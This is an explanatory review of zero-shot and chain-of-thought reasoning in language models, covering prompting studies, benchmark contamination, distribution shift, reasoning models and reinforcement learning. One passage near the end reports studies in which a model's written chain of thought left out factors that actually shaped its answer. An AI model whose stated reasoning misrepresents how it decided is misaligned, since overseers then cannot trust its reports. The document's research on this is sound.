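# Zero-shot reasoning in large language models and its limits in unfamiliar situations, with road traffic as the test case

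## What do "zero-shot" and "novel" mean?

Zero-shot reasoning is when a large language model works through a problem of several steps from the question alone, without a solved example of the task in its input. Current models do this routinely with arithmetic, logic puzzles and everyday planning. How far this ability extends to unfamiliar material is a separate question, and it becomes urgent when a machine has to act in situations its designers did not foresee. Such situations arise constantly in road traffic, because driving has a long tail of events that are each rare but together make up a steady share of what a vehicle encounters.

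### From next-word prediction to reasoning

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, define a language model as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text. In practice it does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the steps:

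p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Whatever such a model writes, be it a sonnet or a plan for crossing a junction, comes out of this loop.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may well continue a question with more questions. To correct this, developers use instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable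 outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the output and issue the reward automatically.

A prompt is the text that a trained model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains a question or an instruction but no solved example of the task, while a few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples before the question. Neither kind changes the model's weights, so whatever the model picks up from the examples lasts only while they remain in its input. Either kind can also be used to request a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer.

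In an invented problem, a car park has 4 rows of 12 spaces. Cars fill 31 spaces, and then 5 cars leave. How many spaces are free?

| Format | What the prompt contains | What a correct output looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The car-park question | 22 |
| Few-shot | Another problem with its answer (3 boxes of 8 pens, 5 pens go missing, 19 are left), perhaps a few more, then the car-park question | 22 |
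| Few-shot with a chain of thought | The same examples with their working (3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19), then the car-park question | 4 × 12 = 48 spaces; 31 − 5 = 26 cars; 48 − 26 = 22 |
| Zero-shot with a chain of thought | The car-park question and a request to think step by step | The same working, with no example to copy it from |

The written steps matter because the model uses them, along with the rest of the text so far, to predict the next token. Once it has written "26 cars", the last subtraction is easy.

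In 2022 a user had to ask for the steps. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without this training answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Longer chains take more computation to run, and they can also go off track or become repetitive. Because reasoning models write out the steps without being asked, the gap between a plain zero-shot prompt and one that asks for steps has narrowed, and zero-shot has become the ordinary way of using a model.

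### Why a zero-shot prompt can pose a familiar problem

These terms describe only the prompt, so a zero-shot problem may still resemble problems in the training data. The car-park question is an example. The web has thousands of exercises that involve multiplying rows by columns and subtracting something, so a model that answers the question zero-shot has seen no example in its prompt but very probably many in pretraining. Zero-shot success alone therefore does not show that a model can cope with novelty. Conversely, a few-shot prompt that gives three sentences in a newly invented code, each with its translation, may set a task unlike anything in the training data.

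"Zero-shot" is easily confused with "novel" because an older meaning of the term does require novelty. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) use "zero-shot generalisation" in this sense, to mean applying learned knowledge to concepts that did not occur in training. In research on language models, the term has come to describe the form of the prompt. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers on natural language processing, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) use it for questions put directly to a model, and note that studies of how such test questions relate to the training data are rare.

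Udandarao and colleagues made that comparison for models that connect images and text. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, from 27 test tasks and counted how often each occurred in five large training sets. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which matched pictures with descriptions while others generated pictures. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples came with about the same gain. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training samples that most resembled the tests. These were image models from 2024 or earlier, and naming a bird takes no chain of thought, so the slope of the line is weak evidence about reasoning. But scores reported as "zero-shot" depended heavily on how familiar the concept was.

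The simplest form of familiarity is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates from semantic duplicates, which have the same logical core as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the item. They searched for both in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They used a similarity search to find candidate passages and a second language model to judge whether each was a duplicate. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the corpus, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. None of the filters that developers commonly use to clean their data removed more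 than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs on its own.

Such near-copies can also raise scores on other questions in the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models on ordinary data, with and without semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test made of stories that call for several inferences. They added four duplicates of a given question per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR, for which the models had received no duplicates, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than with clean data. The researchers call it shallow generalisation when such gains stay within one benchmark and do not extend to related ones. Their evidence that the gains do not extend is weaker. The Olmo model did not improve on a comparable detective test, but it scored close to chance there in any case, and in a separate experiment duplicates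 of MBPP also raised its score on a different set of coding problems. Still, there is a broad middle ground between reciting an answer and handling a new problem, in which a model has practised on questions closely related to those in the test.

### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a formal vocabulary for the distance between practice and test. Let x stand for an input, such as a question or a camera image, and y for the correct answer. A distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing. There is distribution shift when the data that trained a model and the cases it meets in use follow different distributions:

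P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y)

The inequality matters because ordinary training only reduces the average error on the training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, with enough examples, this average approaches the true expected error if the training and test distributions are equal. When they differ, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on new cases. A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it.

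Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), a shift can occur in two places. One is P(x), the mix of inputs. Tamang and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned from photographs of dogs on grass and then receives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog". Similarly, when a driving system from a dry region encounters snow, the street looks different but a red light still means stop.

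The other place is P(y | x), the rule that links input to answer. Hupkes and colleagues cite the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. On the road, a car waiting to turn right at a red light could record the same camera image in the United States and in Europe. In most of the United States it may usually turn once the way is clear, but in most of Europe it must usually wait.

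The technical names for these shifts vary between sources, so "change in inputs" and "change in the rule" are safer. A change in the inputs is almost always called "covariate shift". Hupkes and colleagues call a change in the rule "label shift", and Tamang and colleagues call it "semantic shift". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls it "concept shift" and uses "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs.

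Prompts complicate the division. If the input includes "this is a mascara review" or "this junction is in Munich", two contradictory rules become one rule applied to two different inputs. Hupkes and colleagues point out that prompts often do this by naming the task, which turns a change of rule into a change of input that a model may handle without further training. Much of the promise of language models in unfamiliar situations depends on this conversion, which requires a person or sensor to supply the missing fact.

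A language model's inputs also include more than the problem itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, counts prompt style, available tools and the user's goals as part of the distribution. A model can therefore look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but fail when the goals or hidden assumptions change.

### Four degrees of novelty

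"Out-of-distribution" is still a broad label, since it covers both a dog in a raincoat and an animal unknown to science. The following sections use the finer scale below, which is provisional and not based on a standard taxonomy.

| Degree | What is new | Text example | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instance | Numbers, names, places | The car park has 7 rows of 15 spaces | An ordinary junction that the system has never visited |
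| New surface | Wording or appearance | The car-park question with its letters in reverse order | A stop sign under a layer of snow |
| New combination | The arrangement or the length, while the parts are known | A car park with three levels and twenty successive arrivals and departures | A police officer beside roadworks who holds back traffic although the light is green |
| New rule | A rule or kind of thing not met before | An invented operation in which a ⊕ b means "double a, then subtract b" | An object in the lane of a kind that no training footage contains |

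New instances, surfaces and combinations move P(x) progressively further from what training covered but leave the rule unchanged. The police officer case belongs in this group because officers, roadworks and green lights are all familiar, as is the principle that an officer outranks a light, and only the combination is rare. A new rule changes P(y | x). The unknown object does not quite fit this scheme, because training provided no answer for it that could now be wrong. Tamang and colleagues treat a similar case, a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, as a shift in meaning, and the table uses the same classification.

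*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of "new combination": unseen arrangements of known parts, inputs longer than any in training, and problems whose solutions take more steps than any in training. An input's length doesn't determine how many steps it takes. A three-line logic puzzle may need much more reasoning than a long string of identical letters, which needs almost none. One of the paper's examples is Roman numerals. A model may simply recognise V or XX, but it has to add and subtract to work out that LXXXIX is 89.

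A more novel task is not necessarily harder. Applying ⊕ once to small numbers is easier than computing 47 × 89, though multiplication is far more familiar. The categories also overlap. Defining ⊕ in plain English makes it partly a new combination, because the definition uses known operations. The novelty is purer when a model has to infer the rule from examples. Every entry in the table also depends on the training set. A snow-covered sign is a new surface for a system trained on data from Arizona, but a familiar one for a system trained on data from northern Norway.

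That last point causes the most trouble in practice, because placing a problem on the scale requires knowing what the model was trained on, and for most leading models nobody outside the laboratory can fully check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, and notes that developers have trade secrets to protect. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that take the novelty of their test for granted, sometimes because the training data are not public. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers avoided this difficulty by working at a small scale. They trained a model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then put typos into the test stories. They could be nearly certain that the typos were new to the model, which nobody can be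 about a puzzle given to a commercial system.

Open training data help researchers check whether a problem is novel. Finding a duplicate in the corpus proves that the problem was familiar, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence of novelty, because it may cover little of the data. Spiesberger and colleagues had access to all of Olmo 3's data but could search only 1% of the pretraining text.

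## What shows that models can reason without worked examples?

The early evidence favoured prompts with examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and compared three prompts: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one solved example, and an instruction with as many examples as fitted into the input, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Examples added fairly little on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, where accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They helped more when the model had to manipulate numbers or letters. GPT-3 got 4.0% of four-digit additions right zero-shot and 25.5% few-shot. When random punctuation separated the letters of a word, it recovered the word in about 8% of cases zero-shot and 67% few-shot. Larger models often gained more from the examples than smaller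 ones.

Part of the zero-shot handicap came from unclear requests rather than difficult tasks. Brown and colleagues mention a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person could not be sure which columns to include. An example would show which ones were wanted. Confusion over the expected form of an answer has distorted comparisons of prompts ever since.

### Instruction tuning

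One way to reduce the handicap was to train models on instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google base model with 137 billion weights on 62 collections of language tasks, each rewritten as instructions in ten different wordings, and called the result FLAN. To test whether the training carried over to other kinds of task, they sorted the collections into twelve clusters and trained a separate version of FLAN for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out. The version tested on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was trained on translation and sentiment analysis but not on inference. Its training also left out spotting paraphrases, which the researchers judged too similar to inference.

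With the best wording for each task, FLAN's zero-shot score was higher than GPT-3's on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 of them it also exceeded GPT-3's few-shot score. Two controls suggest that the instructions themselves mattered. Models trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions did much worse on the held-out clusters, and average performance on those clusters rose as the researchers added more kinds of task to the training. However, the method lowered performance on held-out tasks in models with 8 billion weights or fewer. It also did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where instructions are largely redundant.

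In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar result with a much smaller model, T0. It has 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or exceeded GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 9 of 11 datasets from four kinds of task held out of its training. The comparison was also stricter in one respect, because the researchers reported the median score over all their prompt wordings, which 36 contributors had written. Choosing the wording that scored best on questions with known answers would have let information from those questions into a supposedly zero-shot test.

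FLAN and T0 showed that training a model on some tasks helps it with others that the prompt only describes. But most of those tasks need only a short step from question to answer. Problems that require a chain of steps remained hard, and examples again seemed to be the solution. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems into the prompt with their working written out. According to figures that Kojima and colleagues quote, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-weight model PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Nobody had yet checked how much of the gain came from the examples and how much from the working.

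### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues separated the two by asking the model for working without showing it any. Their method uses two prompts per problem. For the car-park problem from earlier, the first prompt gives the question, marks the start of an answer and adds the sentence "Let's think step by step." Because the model continues from that sentence, it might write out the three calculations that lead to 22 free spaces. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's steps, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model writes 22, and a program records the first number in the reply. For multiple-choice questions, the closing phrase is worded to get a letter instead.

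The second prompt is needed because a zero-shot prompt doesn't show what a finished answer looks like. Few-shot prompting needs only one prompt because its examples all end in the same form. The plain zero-shot prompts in the experiment also ended with an answer phrase, so the first stage was the main difference between the two methods.

The researchers tested 17 models with 0.3 to 540 billion weights on 12 datasets. Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Its scores on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems that still take several steps, show the separate effects of examples and working:

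| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Writing out the working accounts for most of the improvement. Eight examples without working raised the MultiArith score by 16 points, while a one-sentence instruction to show working raised it by 61. Examples with working were the best prompt on both tests. With PaLM, they scored 14 points higher on GSM8K than the instruction alone. That gap shrank to about 4 points (74.4% with examples, 70.1% without) when the researchers sampled several chains of thought for each problem and took the most common answer.

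Outside arithmetic, the sentence helped with working out dates, following objects as people swap them, and joining the last letters of four names. Accuracy on the last-letter task rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. The sentence made little difference on two sets of single-step arithmetic problems. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, and chose "house". The expected answer was "child's room", which the model had picked when it did not write out steps.

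Two of the largest gains come partly from the wording of the answer phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step prompt raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the plain prompt probably failed to produce a usable yes or no. When the researchers changed the closing phrase to "The answer is", the plain prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%. The same change shrank the gain on a coin-flipping test from 79 points to 34. The MultiArith result barely changed, with the plain prompt scoring 22.7% and the step-by-step prompt 79.3%, so it is much stronger evidence of reasoning.

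### Wording and model size

The exact wording mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" gave the highest accuracy, 78.7%, followed by the single word "First," with 77.3%. "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. Sentences that discouraged reasoning or had nothing to do with it left accuracy near or below the plain zero-shot level. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. The extra words therefore helped only when they led the model to write out steps.

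Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, automated the search for a better sentence. They collected reasoning produced with the original sentence, discarded the cases with wrong answers, and searched for an opening that made the remaining reasoning most likely. The best opening was an instruction to work the problem out step by step to be sure of the right answer. It raised text-davinci-002's scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. Users of this prompt supply no solved examples, but the search for it required them, so it is zero-shot in a slightly weaker sense than T0's prompts.

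Asking for step-by-step reasoning did almost nothing in the small models that Kojima and colleagues tested. In large models, accuracy rose steeply with size when the prompt asked for steps, but barely changed when it didn't. Few-shot chains of thought showed the same pattern, so in 2022 it was reasonable to think of step-by-step reasoning as a property of very large models.

That threshold has since fallen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, attributes the decline to better methods and to training aimed at chains of thought. Developers can also use distillation, in which a model with far fewer weights learns the reasoning of a large one.

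### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models made the trigger sentence largely redundant, because their training rewards the step-by-step reasoning it was used to request. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model. DeepSeek used a template that told the model to write its reasoning before its answer. It then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and, separately, reasoning placed between two fixed markers. The company used no worked solutions at this stage. Even so, the model learned during training to check its own steps and try alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so the company first collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning for the full model, R1.

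Examples in the prompt have lost much of their value in mathematics, partly because both reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned models are trained on worked solutions. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set, using open models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

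The zero-shot prompt did best once the researchers corrected a flaw in the scoring. Common scoring programs take the last number in the output as the answer, even if the model has put a different number in the answer box. Few-shot prompts had seemed better on GSM8K because their examples taught the models to finish in a format that these programs scored correctly. With the scoring corrected, adding eight examples, chosen by any of several methods, usually gave equal or lower accuracy, and where a few examples did help on GSM8K, the gain was around 0.2 points. Examples with better reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model, did somewhat better than the traditional ones but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt.

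The content of the examples seems to have had little effect on the models. Replacing half of the examples' text with "XXX" usually did little harm. Kojima and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2022, when they put worked commonsense questions into a prompt for algebra problems. The mismatched examples still raised accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%, because both sets were multiple-choice. The same examples helped much less with MultiArith, where the answer is a number.

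Cheng and colleagues did find that the examples clearly raised accuracy for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and for two older models with 7 billion, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. This fits the earlier results, because those came from models that could not yet write out good reasoning by themselves.

### Role prompts and examples today

Users still add to zero-shot prompts, most commonly with a role such as "You are an expert mathematician". Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, on 20 models and seven benchmarks. They compared a plain prompt, "Let's think step by step", and an expert role combined with a request for steps. For the five OpenAI models, all from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the step-by-step sentence changed accuracy on GSM8K by between −2.1 and +0.5 points. The same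 sentence had added 30 points in 2022. The five models already scored 87% to 89% with the plain prompt, although high scores on such a well-known test partly reflect familiarity.

Role prompts outperformed both other prompts in about two thirds of the combinations of model and benchmark. That figure is probably too favourable, because the paper shows only the results for the best role and its best position in the prompt for each combination. Role prompts therefore had several attempts, while the other prompts had only one each. The researchers also ran no significance tests.

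The most striking gain, 44 points for Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights on the algebra test AQuA-RAT, also calls for caution. The model started at 23.2%, barely above chance on questions with five options, yet it solved more than 85% of GSM8K, so it can do a fair amount of algebra. It seems more likely that the scoring program missed many of its answers and that the role prompt changed their form. Results with unsuitable roles also suggest a scoring problem. GPT-4o-mini fell from 78.7% to 20.1% on AQuA-RAT, almost exactly the guessing rate, when given the role of "poet", but scored 79.5% as a "politician", slightly more than with its best expert role.

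*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert roles improved written answers in five of eight categories, including science and extracting information from text. But they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in all four subject groups, with the shortest role description lowering it least. A role apparently helps more with the style and organisation of an answer than with recalling facts.

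Khan and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they describe the interaction between role prompts and trained reasoning as unexplored. The evidence on whether adding examples helps reasoning models is mixed. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against few-shot prompts for R1 because they lower its performance on complex tasks. But *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on a simpler task, sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment, R1's accuracy rose from 76.8% zero-shot to 91.3% with 30 examples.

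The two findings are compatible. A mathematics question normally contains everything the model needs to answer it. But a model cannot work out by reasoning alone where a particular set of labels separates positive reviews from very positive ones, though it can learn this from thirty labelled reviews. Examples are therefore still useful for conveying a convention, even to a model that does not need them to reason.

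### Whether the tasks were new

A sufficiently capable model can solve problems of several steps without a solved example in its prompt. The MultiArith result showed this in 2022, and Cheng and colleagues found that by 2025 examples no longer helped the stronger open models with mathematics. Whether the training data contained the same kinds of problem is much harder to establish, as the researchers mostly acknowledge. Brown and colleagues state that they use the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" without taking a position on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises it from training.

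The FLAN and T0 experiments held out tasks from instruction tuning, but the models may still have seen similar material in pretraining. Sanh and colleagues point to websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for a quiz task. They suspect that such material plays a large part in zero-shot performance generally. They did check that data for T0's held-out tasks had not leaked into pretraining, so T0's results are better evidence of transfer than a score from a model whose training data is undisclosed.

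Kojima and colleagues could not inspect their models' training data, but they argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because the same sentence helped several large models on arithmetic and on quite different tasks. This is a good argument against memorised answers, since text-davinci-002 should have been able to give memorised answers to MultiArith without the steps. It does less to rule out familiar methods, because a request for steps may prompt a model to apply a routine from its training to new numbers.

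Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their three-digit arithmetic problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. This shows that nearly all the problems were new, but not whether the method was. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was doing some kind of calculation. These problems are new instances on the scale of novelty introduced earlier. The last-letter puzzles are too, because Kojima and colleagues built them from randomly chosen names, though finding a last letter and joining letters are both ordinary operations.

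GPT-3's word-unscrambling tasks were the most likely in these early experiments to be unfamiliar to the model. Brown and colleagues thought such tasks were too artificial to be common on the web, but could not rule that out. They were also among the tasks where GPT-3 depended most on examples. It restored 38% of words whose letters had been rotated when given 100 solved examples, but fewer than 4% when given only an instruction.

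## Where does the ability come from?

A language model learns to reason in steps during training, either from the text it learns to predict or from the rewards it receives afterwards. The main explanations conflict less than they seem to, because some address what makes a model start writing steps, others why the steps help, and others what reinforcement learning adds.

### Cues from the training text

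The simplest explanation is imitation. Pretraining text includes a lot of worked reasoning, so a model that predicts text will produce reasoning when its input looks like the start of a worked solution. On this view, "Let's think step by step" works because worked reasoning tended to follow such phrases in training, more than because of its meaning.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, put this to a direct test. They had noticed that when the base model Olmo-3-7B solved problems from MATH-500, a selection from the MATH set, 50% of its correct answers began with a full stop and two line breaks, against 14% of its wrong ones. To find out whether the opening caused the success, they split the probability of a response into two parts, where x is the problem, c the first one or two tokens and y the rest:

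p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The researchers supplied c themselves and let the model write y, without changing its weights. To choose c, they took 20 openings that the model was already likely to produce and, without looking at any correct answers, kept the one whose sampled solutions agreed with each other most often.

The best opening for Olmo was a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. The "Okay" responses were longer on average (6,700 tokens instead of 4,800), but length doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings led to responses about twice as long again and scored worse than no opening.

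Since Olmo's developers publish its training data, the researchers could also change what the model learned. "Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in the data for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated mid-training. When the response had to start with "Chicken" after the usual full stop and line breaks, the model trained on the edited data scored 37.2%, while a model trained on the original data scored 2.4%. The model trained on the original data answered one factorisation problem by inventing another about chicken nuggets. In a separate run, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", a children's game. "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17% accuracy, and "Think step by step" gave 15%.

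This is strong evidence that training data determine which words trigger reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about where the ability to reason comes from, because the edits left the reasoning examples otherwise intact. The effect also varies between models, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Methods rather than stored answers

Once a cue has started the process, the model could be reciting solutions from its training data or applying a method it learned there. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined both possibilities in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated the influence of each of 5 million pretraining documents on a given answer, meaning how much the answer's log-probability would change if the document had counted for slightly more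 in training. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model for every document, so they used an approximation.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope between two points. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For calculations, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The answers to many of the intermediate steps did appear elsewhere in the sample, but those documents had less influence.

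Documents that demonstrated the method ranked much higher. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even when the numbers differed. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so superficial resemblance is unlikely to explain it.

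Brown and colleagues had shown that almost none of the addition problems used to test GPT-3 appeared in its training data, but they could not tell whether the method did. The Cohere results suggest that models do learn such methods from the training data and can apply them to new numbers. But a document's influence did not generally carry over from one type of calculation to another, so the results show no sign of a general reasoning skill. The study also covered only simple mathematics and a small sample of the pretraining data. Rare documents with the exact solutions could exist outside the sample, although Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the results for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers.

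### Linking facts that rarely occur together

Neither account explains why writing the steps down would help. Doing so gives the model no new information, and if its weights contain everything it needs, it should be able to answer immediately.

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trace the benefit of reasoning step by step to how training data are organised. Most documents cover a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names Paris as the capital but may not mention the city's climate, which the article on Paris describes. A question about the climate of France's capital is easier once the model has written "Paris".

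An invented example shows the arithmetic. Some training texts describe mountain villages (A) and their icy roads (B). Others describe icy roads and late buses (C). No text mentions mountain villages together with late buses. The model learns that village roads are icy on 80% of winter mornings, and that buses are late on 90% of icy mornings and 10% of the rest. If altitude affects the buses only through the ice, then:

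P(C | A) = P(B | A) · P(C | B) + P(not B | A) · P(C | not B) = 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74

A model that answers directly was never trained on A together with C, and it tends to give the overall rate of late buses. If 30% of all mornings are icy, that rate is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.34, less than half the correct 0.74. A model that first writes whether the road is icy can use two relationships it has learned well. Each chain of thought assumes either ice or no ice, but the average over many chains approaches 0.74.

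Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap must exist in a simplified case, where variables form a chain and the model sees only neighbouring pairs. For two variables that never occur together, the direct estimate is a uniform guess u. The step-by-step estimate is a mixture of that guess and the true probability p:

λp + (1 − λ)u, with 0 < λ < 1

Its error is therefore only (1 − λ) times the error of the direct guess.

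They also trained small language models on artificial worlds of 100 interrelated yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed only a cluster of variables that influence one another, and certain pairs never appeared together. The models estimated one member of such a pair from the other much better if they first generated values for variables in between, which they could choose themselves. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps also helped little when the samples contained nearly all the variables at once. For pairs that had appeared together in the clusters, direct estimates were already almost perfect, which fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that asking for steps made little difference to single-step arithmetic.

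The steps also failed when the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another. The models then had no reliable links to combine, so they predicted from overall frequencies instead. These artificial worlds are far simpler than language, and their models could not take abstract steps such as appealing to a general principle. The results still show one way a model can connect things it has never seen together.

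### What the written steps store

The architecture of language models gives a second reason to write things down. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and everything it carries from one token to the next could be recomputed from the text so far. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the written steps as the stored state of a longer computation. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. That person could still solve a long problem by leaving intermediate results on the board. In the car-park problem, "26 cars" is one such intermediate result.

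However, the notes don't have to explain how the person reached them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number before storing it and subtract 10 before using it. This would mislead anyone reading the list, but the calculation would still work.

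They propose a way of thinking about reasoning tokens but ran no experiment to test it. They do cite studies in which a chain of thought left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. In the artificial worlds of Prystawski and colleagues, only relevant steps helped, so the content of the steps can matter. But a sensible-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model arrived at its answer.

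### Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The resulting rise in accuracy could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

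pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% success rate on a problem has a pass@1 of 2%, but its pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

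Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks, as in this invented test of two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

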